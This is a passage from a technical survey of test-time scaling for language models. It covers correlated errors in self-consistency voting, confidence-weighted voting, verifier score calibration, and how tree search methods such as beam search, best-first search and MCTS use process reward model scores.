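The formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, so two wrong solutions agree with probability $1/(m-1)$. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often they actually agree. Qwen3 models can solve a problem with or without writing out their reasoning first, so Althoubi could compare the two modes in the same model. The table shows the probability that two incorrect solutions to the same problem share an answer for the 8-billion-parameter model.

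| Benchmark | If wrong answers were equally likely | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (4 options) | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| AIME (integers from 0 to 999) | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Reasoning raised this probability in all ten combinations of benchmark and model size. It also raised the probability on problems the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, in all nine combinations with enough such problems to compare.

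A rough correction replaces $m-1$ with the reciprocal of the measured probability. On GPQA-Diamond with reasoning on, this gives 1.3 effective wrong answers instead of 3, and B would win the example easily. On AIME, it gives 3.8 instead of 999, and A would win narrowly. Counting the possible answers therefore greatly exaggerates the value of agreement.

Independence is also doubtful. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, studied true-or-false questions answered by many equally accurate models whose errors are correlated. Each model errs when a normally distributed variable, part of which all the models share, falls below a threshold. If the models have accuracy $\alpha$ and correlation $\rho$, a majority of an unlimited number of them is wrong exactly when the shared part is low enough, which has probability

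$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt\rho}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the error rate can't fall below 12%, however many models vote. The result covers the best possible way of combining their answers, so better weights based on the answers alone can't remove the floor. Solutions from a single generator could share even more of their errors, and a verifier that misses a mistake once may miss it in every solution that repeats it.

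On hard questions, agreement among solutions can be poor evidence that an answer is correct. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared one solution with a majority vote over 64 on the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B, because it picks the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar problem with a larger model, GPT-4.1. When at least 80% of its solutions to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

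### Confidence-informed self-consistency

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of how to size the weights, reported in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. They used nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters and about 17,000 questions from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Each model wrote 30 solutions per question and rated its own work, so there was no separate verifier.

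The researchers compared four ratings. Response probability is the model's probability for the text of the solution, adjusted for length. For the two verbal ratings, the model wrote a score, which was 0 or 1 in one rating and a number from 0 to 100 in the other. P(True) uses the same request for a 0 or 1, but the score is the probability that the model assigns to "1".

Their method, confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), turns each rating $c_i$ into a weight with a softmax over the solutions to one question:

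$$w_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much differences in confidence affect the vote. A very high temperature gives majority voting and a very low one gives best-of-N. With ratings of 0.55 and 0.95 in the earlier example, B wins when $T$ is below 0.36. Adding a constant to all ratings for a question has no effect, because it cancels in the fraction. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned $T$ for each combination of model and rating on 10% of the data.

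Weighting votes by P(True) made 10 solutions as accurate as a majority vote over 18.6 solutions on average, a 46% reduction in the number of solutions needed. With 5 solutions, the reduction was 41%. When both methods used 10 solutions, weighting raised accuracy by only a relative 1.1% overall, 2.0% on MATH and 0.6% on GSM8K. Majority voting improves slowly at this point, so it needs many more solutions to match even a small gain in accuracy. Returning only the solution with the highest confidence score out of 10 lowered accuracy by a relative 4.5% compared with majority voting.

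Taubenfeld and colleagues also added up the ratings without the tuned softmax. With 10 solutions, removing it reduced the savings from 46% to 32% for P(True), from 31% to 24% for response probability and from 30% to 20% for the 0–100 rating. The softmax keeps the order of the ratings, so its whole benefit came from changing their relative sizes. With an untuned softmax at $T=1$, the 0–100 rating saved nothing with 10 solutions and lowered accuracy by 2.6% with 30. If the ratings enter the formula on their original scale, a difference of five points multiplies a weight by $e^5\approx148$, so a few solutions decide the vote.

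They then asked which measure of confidence quality predicts success in voting. Within-question discrimination (WQD) compares pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same question, and is the share of pairs in which the correct solution has the higher rating. Except for how it treats ties, WQD is the same as within-problem AUROC with every pair weighted equally.

| Rating | Saving with 10 solutions | WQD | Brier score | ECE |
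|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.182 | 0.030 |
| Response probability | 31% | 59.0% | 0.192 | 0.090 |
| Verbal, 0–100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.173 | 0.046 |
| Verbal, 0 or 1 | 10% | 52.2% | 0.187 | 0.005 |

The rating with by far the lowest calibration error helped least. WQD correctly ordered the four ratings by how much they helped, while ECE and the Brier score did not. With only four ratings, however, a random ordering would be correct one time in 24. The ECE and Brier scores were also measured after temperature scaling, which can produce a low ECE by moving scores towards the base rate.

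In a later, less encouraging study, Althoubi compared seven confidence-weighted voting methods with majority voting on eight models and five benchmarks, using eight solutions per problem. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. The weighted vote matched the majority vote in 98.5% of cases. In the other 1.5%, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

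The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Each of Althoubi's comparisons used between 83 and 500 problems, far too few to detect an improvement of around 1%, and the average effect was positive but tiny, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues pooled about 150,000 combinations of model and question. The studies also used different signals, some of which didn't have a consistent direction. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals for Qwen3-8B, the log-probability of the final answer got a positive weight with reasoning off and a negative one with reasoning on.

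### Why calibration across problems gives the wrong magnitudes

The best-calibrated rating was the least useful for voting, even though voting requires scores of the right size. This is because the optimal weight depends on the likelihood ratio $f_1(s)/f_0(s)$ and the generator's accuracy $q$ for each individual problem, and calibration over a whole collection of problems determines neither.

A score that reports only how hard a problem is can be calibrated, yet have a likelihood ratio of 1 on every problem. Every solution to a problem then gets the same weight, and weighted voting reduces to majority voting. Bahuguna found roughly this pattern in a real signal, the margin by which a model prefers its chosen option letter over the next best. Over all GPQA-Diamond questions, the model preferred its answer by odds of more than 22,000 to 1 in 82% of correct solutions and 76% of incorrect ones.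 Between correct and incorrect solutions to the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −5.0 to 2.2.

A score can have the wrong magnitude for voting even if its likelihood ratio is informative and the same on every problem. Suppose the scores of 0.55 and 0.95 are calibrated over a collection in which half of all solutions are correct, and each problem has five possible answers. On a problem that the generator solves half the time, the weights are the same as before and A wins. On a problem that it solves 20% of the time, $q(m-1)/(1-q)=1$, so the second term of the weight is zero and B wins by 2.94 to 0.60. The generator does no better than guessing on this problem, so agreement between its solutions is not evidence that they are correct. A constant shift in one problem's scores can therefore change the result of a vote, although it doesn't affect best-of-N.

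Training on pairs of solutions to the same problem supplies part of the information that weighted voting needs. Let $R_i$ be the likelihood ratio of solution $i$. If exactly one of solutions $i$ and $j$ is correct, the probability that it is solution $i$ is $R_i/(R_i+R_j)$. The usual pairwise loss fits this probability with a logistic function of the difference between the two raw scores, so a perfectly trained verifier would output $\log R_i$ plus an unknown constant. A score used for voting therefore doesn't have to start as a calibrated probability, but its zero point has to be set separately.

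### Fitting the weights to real verifiers

Kuang and colleagues tried to learn weights for 35 generator-PRM pairs, made from five generators and seven PRMs. They first used the labels to estimate the best weighting function for each question. These functions varied a lot between questions and between pairs, and they consistently gave low PRM scores negative weights. The resulting accuracy is only an upper bound, because in practice the labels of the solutions being voted on aren't available.

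Kuang and colleagues' most successful practical rule uses $w=\text{logit}(p)-\text{logit}(b)$, where $b$ is an adjustable score at which a solution has zero weight. If scores are calibrated and wrong answers are equally likely, setting $b=1/m$ gives the optimal weight. They instead chose the $b$ that gave the highest accuracy on 1,000 labelled questions for MATH and 100 for MATH500. A simpler rule, $w=p-b$, performed almost as well. Its best $b$ was above zero for every generator, which supports giving negative weights to low-scoring solutions.

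The table shows accuracy on MATH with 32 solutions per question, averaged over the five generators, for the five PRMs with detailed results.

| PRM | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Vote with raw scores | Vote with fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
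| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Majority voting does not use the PRM, so its higher figure in the last row suggests that some generators' solutions were different in that row. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

On average across the 35 combinations, the fitted weights matched the best accuracy of raw-score voting with 37.1% of the compute on MATH and 21.3% on MATH500. The large compute saving on MATH500 reflects a mostly small difference in accuracy. With 112 solutions per question on that benchmark, the fitted weights beat raw scores by 2.4 percentage points for one of the five PRMs and by 0.3 to 0.7 points for three, and were 0.1 points worse for the fifth.

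A more literal use of the theory did worse. Kuang and colleagues estimated $f_1$ and $f_0$ from all the labelled questions together, and $q$ from the PRM's scores on the current question. The typical error in $q$ was more than 0.2 for most PRMs. In an experiment with Qwen-PRM-7B, accuracy was 58.5% with both estimates, 62.4% with the true $q$, 62.6% with score distributions estimated separately for each question, and 65.8% with both improvements. With a simulated PRM whose score distributions were the same on every question, the theoretical weights beat the fitted log-odds by 57.1% to 55.8%. The weak point in practice is therefore estimating the weights for an individual problem.

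Fitted weights also depend on the models. Althoubi trained combinations of confidence signals on one model family and applied them to another. Most still ranked well, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. But in one case the ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a combination trained on the second family. A change of subject may matter less. Kuang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and a PRM for general subjects, fitting the log-odds rule on one MMLU-Pro subject and testing it on the others. It averaged 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for raw-score voting.

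### When voting beats best-of-N

As N grows, weighted voting settles on the answer whose share of the generator's solutions, multiplied by the average weight of the solutions that reach it, is largest. If there is only one wrong answer, and correct solutions have an average weight of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4, the correct answer wins whenever the generator reaches it more than a third of the time, while majority voting needs more than half. Iwase and colleagues prove a similar result for weights based on how often an answer comes back when the generator rewrites the end of a solution.

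The average weight depends on all of an answer's solutions, so a few overrated ones have a limited effect. In the earlier example of a strict verifier that overrates 1% of all solutions, best-of-N accuracy fell to 7% at N = 256. Suppose the overrated solutions score 1 and the others have their calibrated scores of 0.886 and 0.088. With each solution sampled, the correct answer gains about 0.12 in total weight on average, and all the wrong answers together gain about 0.09. The accuracy of weighted voting would therefore approach 100% as N grows, even if all the wrong solutions gave the same answer.

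Weighted voting can fail in a way that a better ranking may not fix. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that it can keep choosing an inferior answer however many solutions it samples, even if a reward model gives the exact reward of each one. Weighted voting adds up the rewards of all the solutions that give the same answer, so it favours an answer with half the reward of the best one if the generator produces it more than twice as often. With the same rewards, best-of-N would choose the best answer if it were sampled even once.

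Real verifiers are rarely that good. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier with a pairwise loss and compared the selection rules on 32 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter generator.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
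| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Average score with penalty | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The last method averages the scores for each answer instead of adding them, then subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with few solutions. On AIME, both this method and weighted voting stayed 2.2 to 5.6 points ahead of majority voting for N from 2 to 128, while best-of-N levelled off and then declined. The verifier added only about 2% to the compute.

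The case for voting is stronger when the signal is weaker. When Kuang and colleagues used a model's own P(True) ratings on MATH500, best-of-N was right 36.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for both majority voting and raw-score voting and 62.0% for voting with fitted log-odds. The differences were much smaller in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, which used 16 answers per trivia question. Choosing the most confident answer was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 78.6% for majority voting and 79.1% for confidence-weighted voting. At least one of the 16 answers was correct for 87.2% of questions, so all three rules missed an available correct answer on many questions.

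Best-of-N can beat weighted voting when the PRM is strong. In the MATH results of Kuang and colleagues, best-of-N beat raw-score voting with Qwen-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-1.5B, and voting won only with the fitted weights. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) reports two settings with GPT-4o solutions in which majority voting was much weaker than the PRM, and combining the two did not improve on the PRM alone.

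When majority voting is strong, weighting the votes by PRM score may improve accuracy only slightly. In *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), weighting 64 solutions by a strong 7-billion-parameter PRM changed accuracy by −0.7 to +2.5 points across six combinations of generator and benchmark. A small network that reads the generator's internal states gave better weights in all six, with gains of 1.1 to 6.7 points over majority voting.

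## Tree search: comparing partial solutions of different lengths

Best-of-N and voting choose an answer only after every solution is finished. Tree search scores solutions while the generator is still writing them, and uses the scores to decide which prefixes to extend and which to drop. The possible solutions form a tree, with the problem at the root, a branch for each possible next step and a leaf for each finished solution. Dropping bad prefixes early can save compute, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a search has dropped every prefix of a correct solution, no later compute can recover it. Dropping a prefix is safe only if a test proves that it can't lead to a correct solution, and a learned value model generally can't prove that.

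### What each algorithm needs from the scores

Beam search keeps the $K$ best prefixes with $t$ steps, has the generator write several next steps for each, scores the results and keeps the $K$ best prefixes with $t+1$ steps. It compares only prefixes of the same problem at the same depth, so only the order of their scores matters. Applying a different strictly increasing transformation to the scores at each depth would leave the search unchanged. Hariri and colleagues accordingly conclude that for pruning, order within a problem often matters more than calibration across problems.

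Some variants also use the size of the scores. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds on one called REBASE, which divides a fixed number of new steps among the prefixes in proportion to $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is the score. At $T=0.2$, a prefix with a score of 0.8 gets 2.7 times as many new steps as one with a score of 0.6. Park and colleagues propose adapting the width of the beam to the chance of success, which requires actual probabilities.

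Best-first search keeps all unexpanded prefixes in a single list and extends the one with the highest score, whatever its length. It may have to compare a two-step prefix with a twelve-step one, so its scores must be comparable across depths.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) works in rounds. In each round, it walks down the tree to a prefix at the edge, extends it, scores the result and adds that score to the running average of every prefix on the path. At a fork $z$, the usual rule takes the branch $a$ with the largest value of

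$$Q(z,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(z)}{n(z,a)}},$$

where $Q(z,a)$ is the branch's average score, $n(z)$ counts the visits to the fork and $n(z,a)$ counts those that took this branch. The second term is an exploration bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried.

The size of the scores matters here. Suppose a fork has had 20 visits, 15 to a branch that averages 0.8 and 5 to one that averages 0.6, and $c=0.3$. With the exploration bonus added, the totals are 0.93 and 0.83, so the search takes the first branch. If we divide every score by ten, the totals become 0.21 and 0.29, and it takes the second. Retuning $c$ would correct this, but it can't correct for a transformation that changes the order of the averages. For example, a branch with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 averages 0.55, which is higher than the average of a branch with two scores of 0.5. If we take the square root of every score, the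 first branch averages 0.70 and the second 0.71.

### Scores that shrink with depth

Whether scores at different depths are comparable depends partly on what they estimate. Scores learned from human labels estimate whether a step is correct, while scores learned from rollout labels estimate the probability of success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the name PRM only for models that judge step correctness. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines step correctness by the position of the first error, because it may be unclear what "correct" means for later steps.

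The probability that all steps so far are correct tends to fall as a solution grows, because each new step may contain a mistake. If each step is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability is 0.60 after ten steps and 0.36 after twenty. A verifier's estimate may occasionally rise when a later step makes an earlier one look more plausible, but if the estimates are exact probabilities, they can't rise on average. A product of step probabilities can never rise as steps are added.

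This decline is harmless in beam search but can mislead best-first search. Suppose a verifier gives a prefix with $t$ steps the score $0.8^t$ times its true success probability. At any one depth, it multiplies all the probabilities by the same number, so the order there is perfect. The first step of a solution has two candidates, with success probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30. The search extends the better one, and the solution goes well:

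| Steps | Success probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.416 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.358 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.279 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.236 |
| **1 (the other candidate)** | **0.30** | **0.240** |

After six steps, best-first search leaves a prefix with a 90% chance of success and goes back to one with a 30% chance. Beam search would make the same choices with these scores as with the true probabilities.

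Real scores don't always shrink by the same factor, so developers use approximate corrections instead of dividing by $0.8^t$. *BFS-Prover* (2025) describes a best-first search for formal proofs that ranks a path by the total log-probability of its steps under the generator, divided by $L^\alpha$, where $L$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Without the division, a path of ten steps with probability 0.9 each scores −1.05 and ranks below a single step with probability 0.5, which scores −0.69. With $\alpha=1$, the scores are −0.11 and −0.69, so the longer path ranks first. A larger $\alpha$ favours deeper paths, so the developer has to tune it.

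### Success probability has no average drift

Success probability behaves differently. To succeed from prefix $x$, the generator must write some next step $s$ and then succeed from there. If $G(s\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $s$, then

$$V_G(x)=\sum_s G(s\mid x)\,V_G(x+s).$$

The success probability of a prefix therefore equals the expected success probability after the next step. For example, a prefix at 0.5 may move to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances, which average to 0.5. This property makes the sequence of success probabilities a martingale. *BRIAR* (2026) states the property for language-model reasoning, and *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proves it for robots.

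The property also fixes how much the success probability moves in total. Let $V_t$ be its value after $t$ steps, ending at 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t (V_{t+1}-V_t)^2\Bigr]=V_0(1-V_0),$$

an identity that *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) uses in robotics. The right-hand side is the variance of the final outcome. Without drift, the changes at different steps are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to this variance. The total is never more than 0.25, however long the solution.

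Both facts can be used to test value models. An evaluator samples solutions from the generator without filtering, scores every prefix and uses the answer checker's verdict as the last score. If the scores are exact success probabilities, the average change from one step to the next is zero at every depth and among prefixes with any given score. A steady fall before the end suggests that the scores estimate step correctness. The evaluator should compare successive scores of the same solution, because the solutions that reach twenty steps may come from harder problems than those that stop at five.

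Noise increases the sum of squared changes between successive scores. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty changes add $20\times2\times0.01=0.4$ to the expected sum, while changes in the true success probability contribute at most 0.25. The test can't detect a lack of information, though, because a model that gives every prefix the overall success rate also has no average drift.

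The samples must be unfiltered because search itself makes scores drift upwards. Suppose a prefix has a success probability of 0.5, and each next step moves it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Generating four candidate steps and keeping the best raises the expected success probability to 0.76, which is real progress. But if all four candidates stay at 0.5 and the scores have random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best score still averages about 0.60. Rising scores during a search are therefore neither a sign of miscalibration nor proof of progress. Sampling from a stronger generator than the one the value model is meant for would probably also make scores drift upwards, even if the model is accurate.

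According to Hariri and colleagues, the exact success probability is the best score for a search that commits to one prefix and returns a single completion. If the search collects several finished solutions and chooses among them, the value of extending a prefix also depends on the solutions already collected, so even an exact success probability isn't always the best guide.

### A test against best-of-N

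*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares tree search with best-of-N on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored them. Best-of-N chose, from eight solutions, the one whose last step the PRM scored highest. Beam search kept four prefixes and sampled six next steps for each, while MCTS and best-first search sampled eight.

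| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated (best-of-N = 1) | Reached a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 72.7% | 1 | 98.2% |
| Beam search | 71.8% | 2.5 | 98.7% |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9 | 97.8% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 | 52.7% |

The differences in accuracy between best-of-N, beam search and MCTS aren't statistically significant, even though the two search methods used much more compute. MCTS had the highest accuracy on six of the 23 sets, more than any other method, but scored 31.7% on one set where best-of-N scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-N 72.6%, but MCTS would still use about eleven times as many tokens.

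Best-first search reached a final answer only about half the time, despite generating eight times as many tokens as best-of-N. One would expect this failure if scores weren't comparable across depths. The PRM comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, which treats PRMs as judges of step correctness. Such a model should score a flawless opening near 1, so the search would keep returning to short prefixes. Cinquin and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. They tried a version of best-first search meant to favour deeper prefixes, which reached 48.1%. But their formula multiplies the score by the number of levels remaining, which would favour shallow prefixes, so we can learn little about depth corrections from this result.

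They also report that the PRM becomes less reliable with reasoning depth. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Depth here means distance from the end, so the less reliable scores are those of early prefixes. Some of this decline is unavoidable. For an exact success probability $V_t$ and outcome $Y$, the covariance of $V_t$ and $Y$ equals the variance of $V_t$, so their correlation is

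$$\frac{\text{sd}(V_t)}{\text{sd}(Y)}.$$

Early in a solution, $V_t$ varies less because little has been decided, so the correlation is lower even for a perfect value model. The decline alone doesn't show a flaw in the PRM. The finished solutions give better evidence of a ranking problem, since at least one of the eight was correct 79.8% of the time, but best-of-N returned a correct one only 72.7% of the time.

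### Noisy scores keep the search switching

Best-first search can also fail because scores are noisy, even if they don't shrink with depth. In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used a value model to score ten correct solutions to each of a set of GSM8K problems. They found that scores for the same problem varied widely, especially on hard problems, and that a best-first search guided by such scores often jumps between paths and leaves many unfinished.

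This happens easily. Suppose ten prefixes are equally promising and their scores differ only by random error. The search extends the highest-scoring prefix by one step, and the new prefix gets a fresh random error. The search stays on the same path only if the new score beats the other nine old scores. It doesn't have to beat the score of the prefix it extends, so it needs to be in the top two of all eleven scores. The probability of this is 2/11, or 18%.

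To reduce the noise, Wang and colleagues averaged several verifiers and changed the training target. The new target includes both rollout results and the value model's own estimates for later prefixes of the same solution, a technique called temporal-difference learning. The no-drift property justifies using these estimates, because the expected success probability at a later step equals the current one.

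With both changes, best-first search improved from 82.4% to 84.7% on GSM8K, using slightly fewer tokens. On 500 MATH problems, it improved only from 38.2% to 38.8% and used 17% more tokens. Merging prefixes that differ only in wording saved more compute. With all the changes, best-first search reached 85.2% on GSM8K using 870 tokens per problem, while best-of-N reached 81.9% using 830. Part of this gain may come from the better verifier, which could also help best-of-N.

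Song and colleagues address PRM errors on text that differs from the training data. They run the PRM several times on the same prefix, switching off a random part of the network each time, and use the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty. In one example, an incorrect step scored 0.85 with a standard deviation of about 0.18, while a correct step scored 0.76 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Their search spends extra PRM runs on uncertain prefixes whose scores are close to the best reliable one. These runs add fairly little time, because generating one step takes as long as about 18 of them.

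Across 15 pairs of generator and PRM on MATH-500, their method with fixed rules averaged 70.6% accuracy, versus 64.6% for beam search and 64.1% for best-of-N. Removing the uncertainty estimates lowered its accuracy by 2.1 to 6.8 percentage points in three pairs. But removing them also meant using a single PRM run instead of an average of several, so some of the drop may come from the loss of averaging alone.

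The paper also argues theoretically that the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$ if unfamiliar prefixes appear at a constant rate and each wrong choice lowers the probability of success by at least a fixed amount. With repeated scoring, the bound on the loss grows only as $\sqrt{T\log T}$. But this bound requires more PRM runs at each successive step and assumes that their average is unbiased. If every run overrates the same kind of mistake, averaging more runs won't correct the error.

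### How errors build up, and how backtracking helps

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study a search that chooses its next step at random, with probability proportional to $G(s\mid x)\,\hat V(x+s)$, where $\hat V$ is the value model's score. With exact scores, the no-drift equation shows that these weights add up to $V(x)$, so the search chooses step $s$ with probability

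$$G(s\mid x)\,\frac{V(x+s)}{V(x)}.$$

Multiplying these probabilities along a whole solution $y$ cancels all the intermediate values. The product is 0 if $y$ is incorrect; otherwise, it is the generator's probability of writing $y$ divided by its probability of solving the problem. The search therefore returns only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as the generator produces them.

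With learned scores, the weights no longer add up to $\hat V(x)$, so the values don't cancel and every step can add a small error. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a generator that writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random. A string is correct if it contains no c. Suppose the value model is exact, except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%. The search then writes a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. After 100 letters, the string of all a's is about 105 times as common as it should be. Every string is still correct in this example, but the strings are less varied.

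A delay can also reduce quality. If the score for each prefix reflects only the steps before the latest one, every candidate next step gets the same score, so the scores don't help choose between them and the search does no better than the generator alone.

If the learned scores themselves satisfy the no-drift equation, even for a slightly wrong target, the intermediate values cancel again and the errors don't build up. Ordinary training on rollouts doesn't guarantee this. Low drift is therefore useful for this kind of search, apart from being evidence about calibration.

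For other value models, Rohatgi and colleagues propose a random walk that can also go backwards. From prefix $x$, the walk either adds a step $s$, with weight $G(s\mid x)\,\hat V(x+s)$, or removes the last step, with weight $\hat V(x)$. With exact scores, the forward weights add up to the backward weight, so the walk is equally likely to go forwards or backwards. If the value model overrated $x$, its extensions tend to have a smaller total weight, and the walk is more likely to go backwards. This rule compares the sizes of scores at neighbouring depths.

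If the answer checker scores finished solutions and every partial solution's score is within a constant factor of its true success probability, the walk's finished solutions converge to the correct proportions. The number of moves grows with the square of the solution's length. Including retries, it grows with the cube, although a modified version of the walk avoids this extra factor. The guarantee is weaker without a checker.

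The condition on the scores is also stricter than requiring a low ECE or Brier score. A prefix with a success probability of 0.001 and a score of 0.01 adds almost nothing to either measure, but its score is ten times too high. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee from a bound on the absolute error alone.

The experiments are on small tasks, none of which involve mathematical reasoning. In one, a small language model completes strings of brackets, and no tested setting of two common search methods beat the walk on both accuracy and variety. The benefits mostly came with extra compute.

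### When search beats best-of-N

Song and colleagues' results show that beam search can help, depending on the models. The table gives beam search's accuracy on MATH-500 minus best-of-N's, in percentage points, averaged over budgets of 4 to 256 candidate solutions.

| Generator | Math-Shepherd PRM | Skywork PRM | Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.4 | +6.9 | +5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −4.0 | +5.7 | +5.0 |
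| Qwen2.5-3B | −7.2 | +1.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.8 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.6 | +1.2 | +2.6 |

With the Skywork and Qwen PRMs, beam search won in eight of ten cases, and the gains were largest for the two weakest generators. Both losses were with Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate of the five generators. This fits the null result of Cinquin and colleagues, who used a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, beam search lost in four of five cases, perhaps because hard labels push the scores of most promising prefixes close to 1.

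*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a search that can backtrack. Its method, Width-Limited Tree Search (WLTS), averages scores and adds an exploration bonus as MCTS does, but keeps only a fixed number of prefixes at each depth. Once a depth reaches that limit, the search can extend only prefixes at that depth or deeper. This stops it from using its budget on short prefixes, and should also limit the harm from scores that shrink with depth.

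The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks. Where available, the number of tokens generated per problem is in brackets, in thousands. The two Llama columns use the same benchmarks, and the Qwen column uses harder ones. All the search methods had a target of up to 16 finished solutions.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B with a trained PRM | Llama-3.1-8B as its own verifier | Qwen3-14B as its own verifier |
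|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 39.6 | 39.6 | 31.5 |
| Best-of-N | 54.3 (15) | 40.2 | 38.8 (36) |
| Beam search | 56.9 (10) | 42.5 | 40.7 (48) |
| MCTS | 56.1 (65) | 42.1 | 41.2 (115) |
| WLTS | 62.4 (21) | 45.1 | 45.7 (30) |

With the trained PRM, beam search beat best-of-N while generating about a third fewer tokens. When Llama judged its own work, best-of-N was barely better than a single solution, but WLTS still gained 5.5 points. Search can therefore help even when the verifier is weak.

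Only part of the WLTS gain comes from the tree. For Qwen3-14B, the basic method reached 41.7%, one point above beam search, using fewer than half as many tokens. Most of the remaining gain came from deleting the relatives of each finished solution, which forces the search to try different openings. The full method also stops when enough finished solutions agree on an answer and returns the highest-scoring solution with that answer. This adds an element of voting, which the best-of-N baseline lacks.

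Backtracking to an earlier prefix rescued some solutions. With Qwen3-14B, 10 of the 60 successful runs on AIME 2024 and 9 of the 51 on AIME 2025 first reached a wrong final answer and found the correct one only after backtracking. Of the 60 successful AIME 2024 runs, 59 backtracked at least once, but this is weaker evidence because such moves are routine in this kind of search.

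## Deciding how many solutions to sample

Best-of-N, voting and tree search don't specify how many solutions to generate. A fixed number wastes compute on easy problems and may be too small for hard ones. A value model could set a separate budget for each problem by scoring it before the generator has written anything. The budget depends on the size of the score, so ranking the problems correctly isn't enough.

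### From a success probability to a budget

Let $p$ be the probability that a single sample is correct. If $N$ samples are independent, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. To get at least one correct sample with probability $C$, we need $(1-p)^N\le 1-C$. Taking logarithms, and remembering that $\log(1-p)$ is negative, gives

$$N\ge\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up to a whole number. Park and colleagues use this formula to set the budget for each problem, a method they call instance-adaptive scaling. When $p$ is small and $C=0.99$, $N$ is about $4.6/p$, so halving the score doubles the budget.

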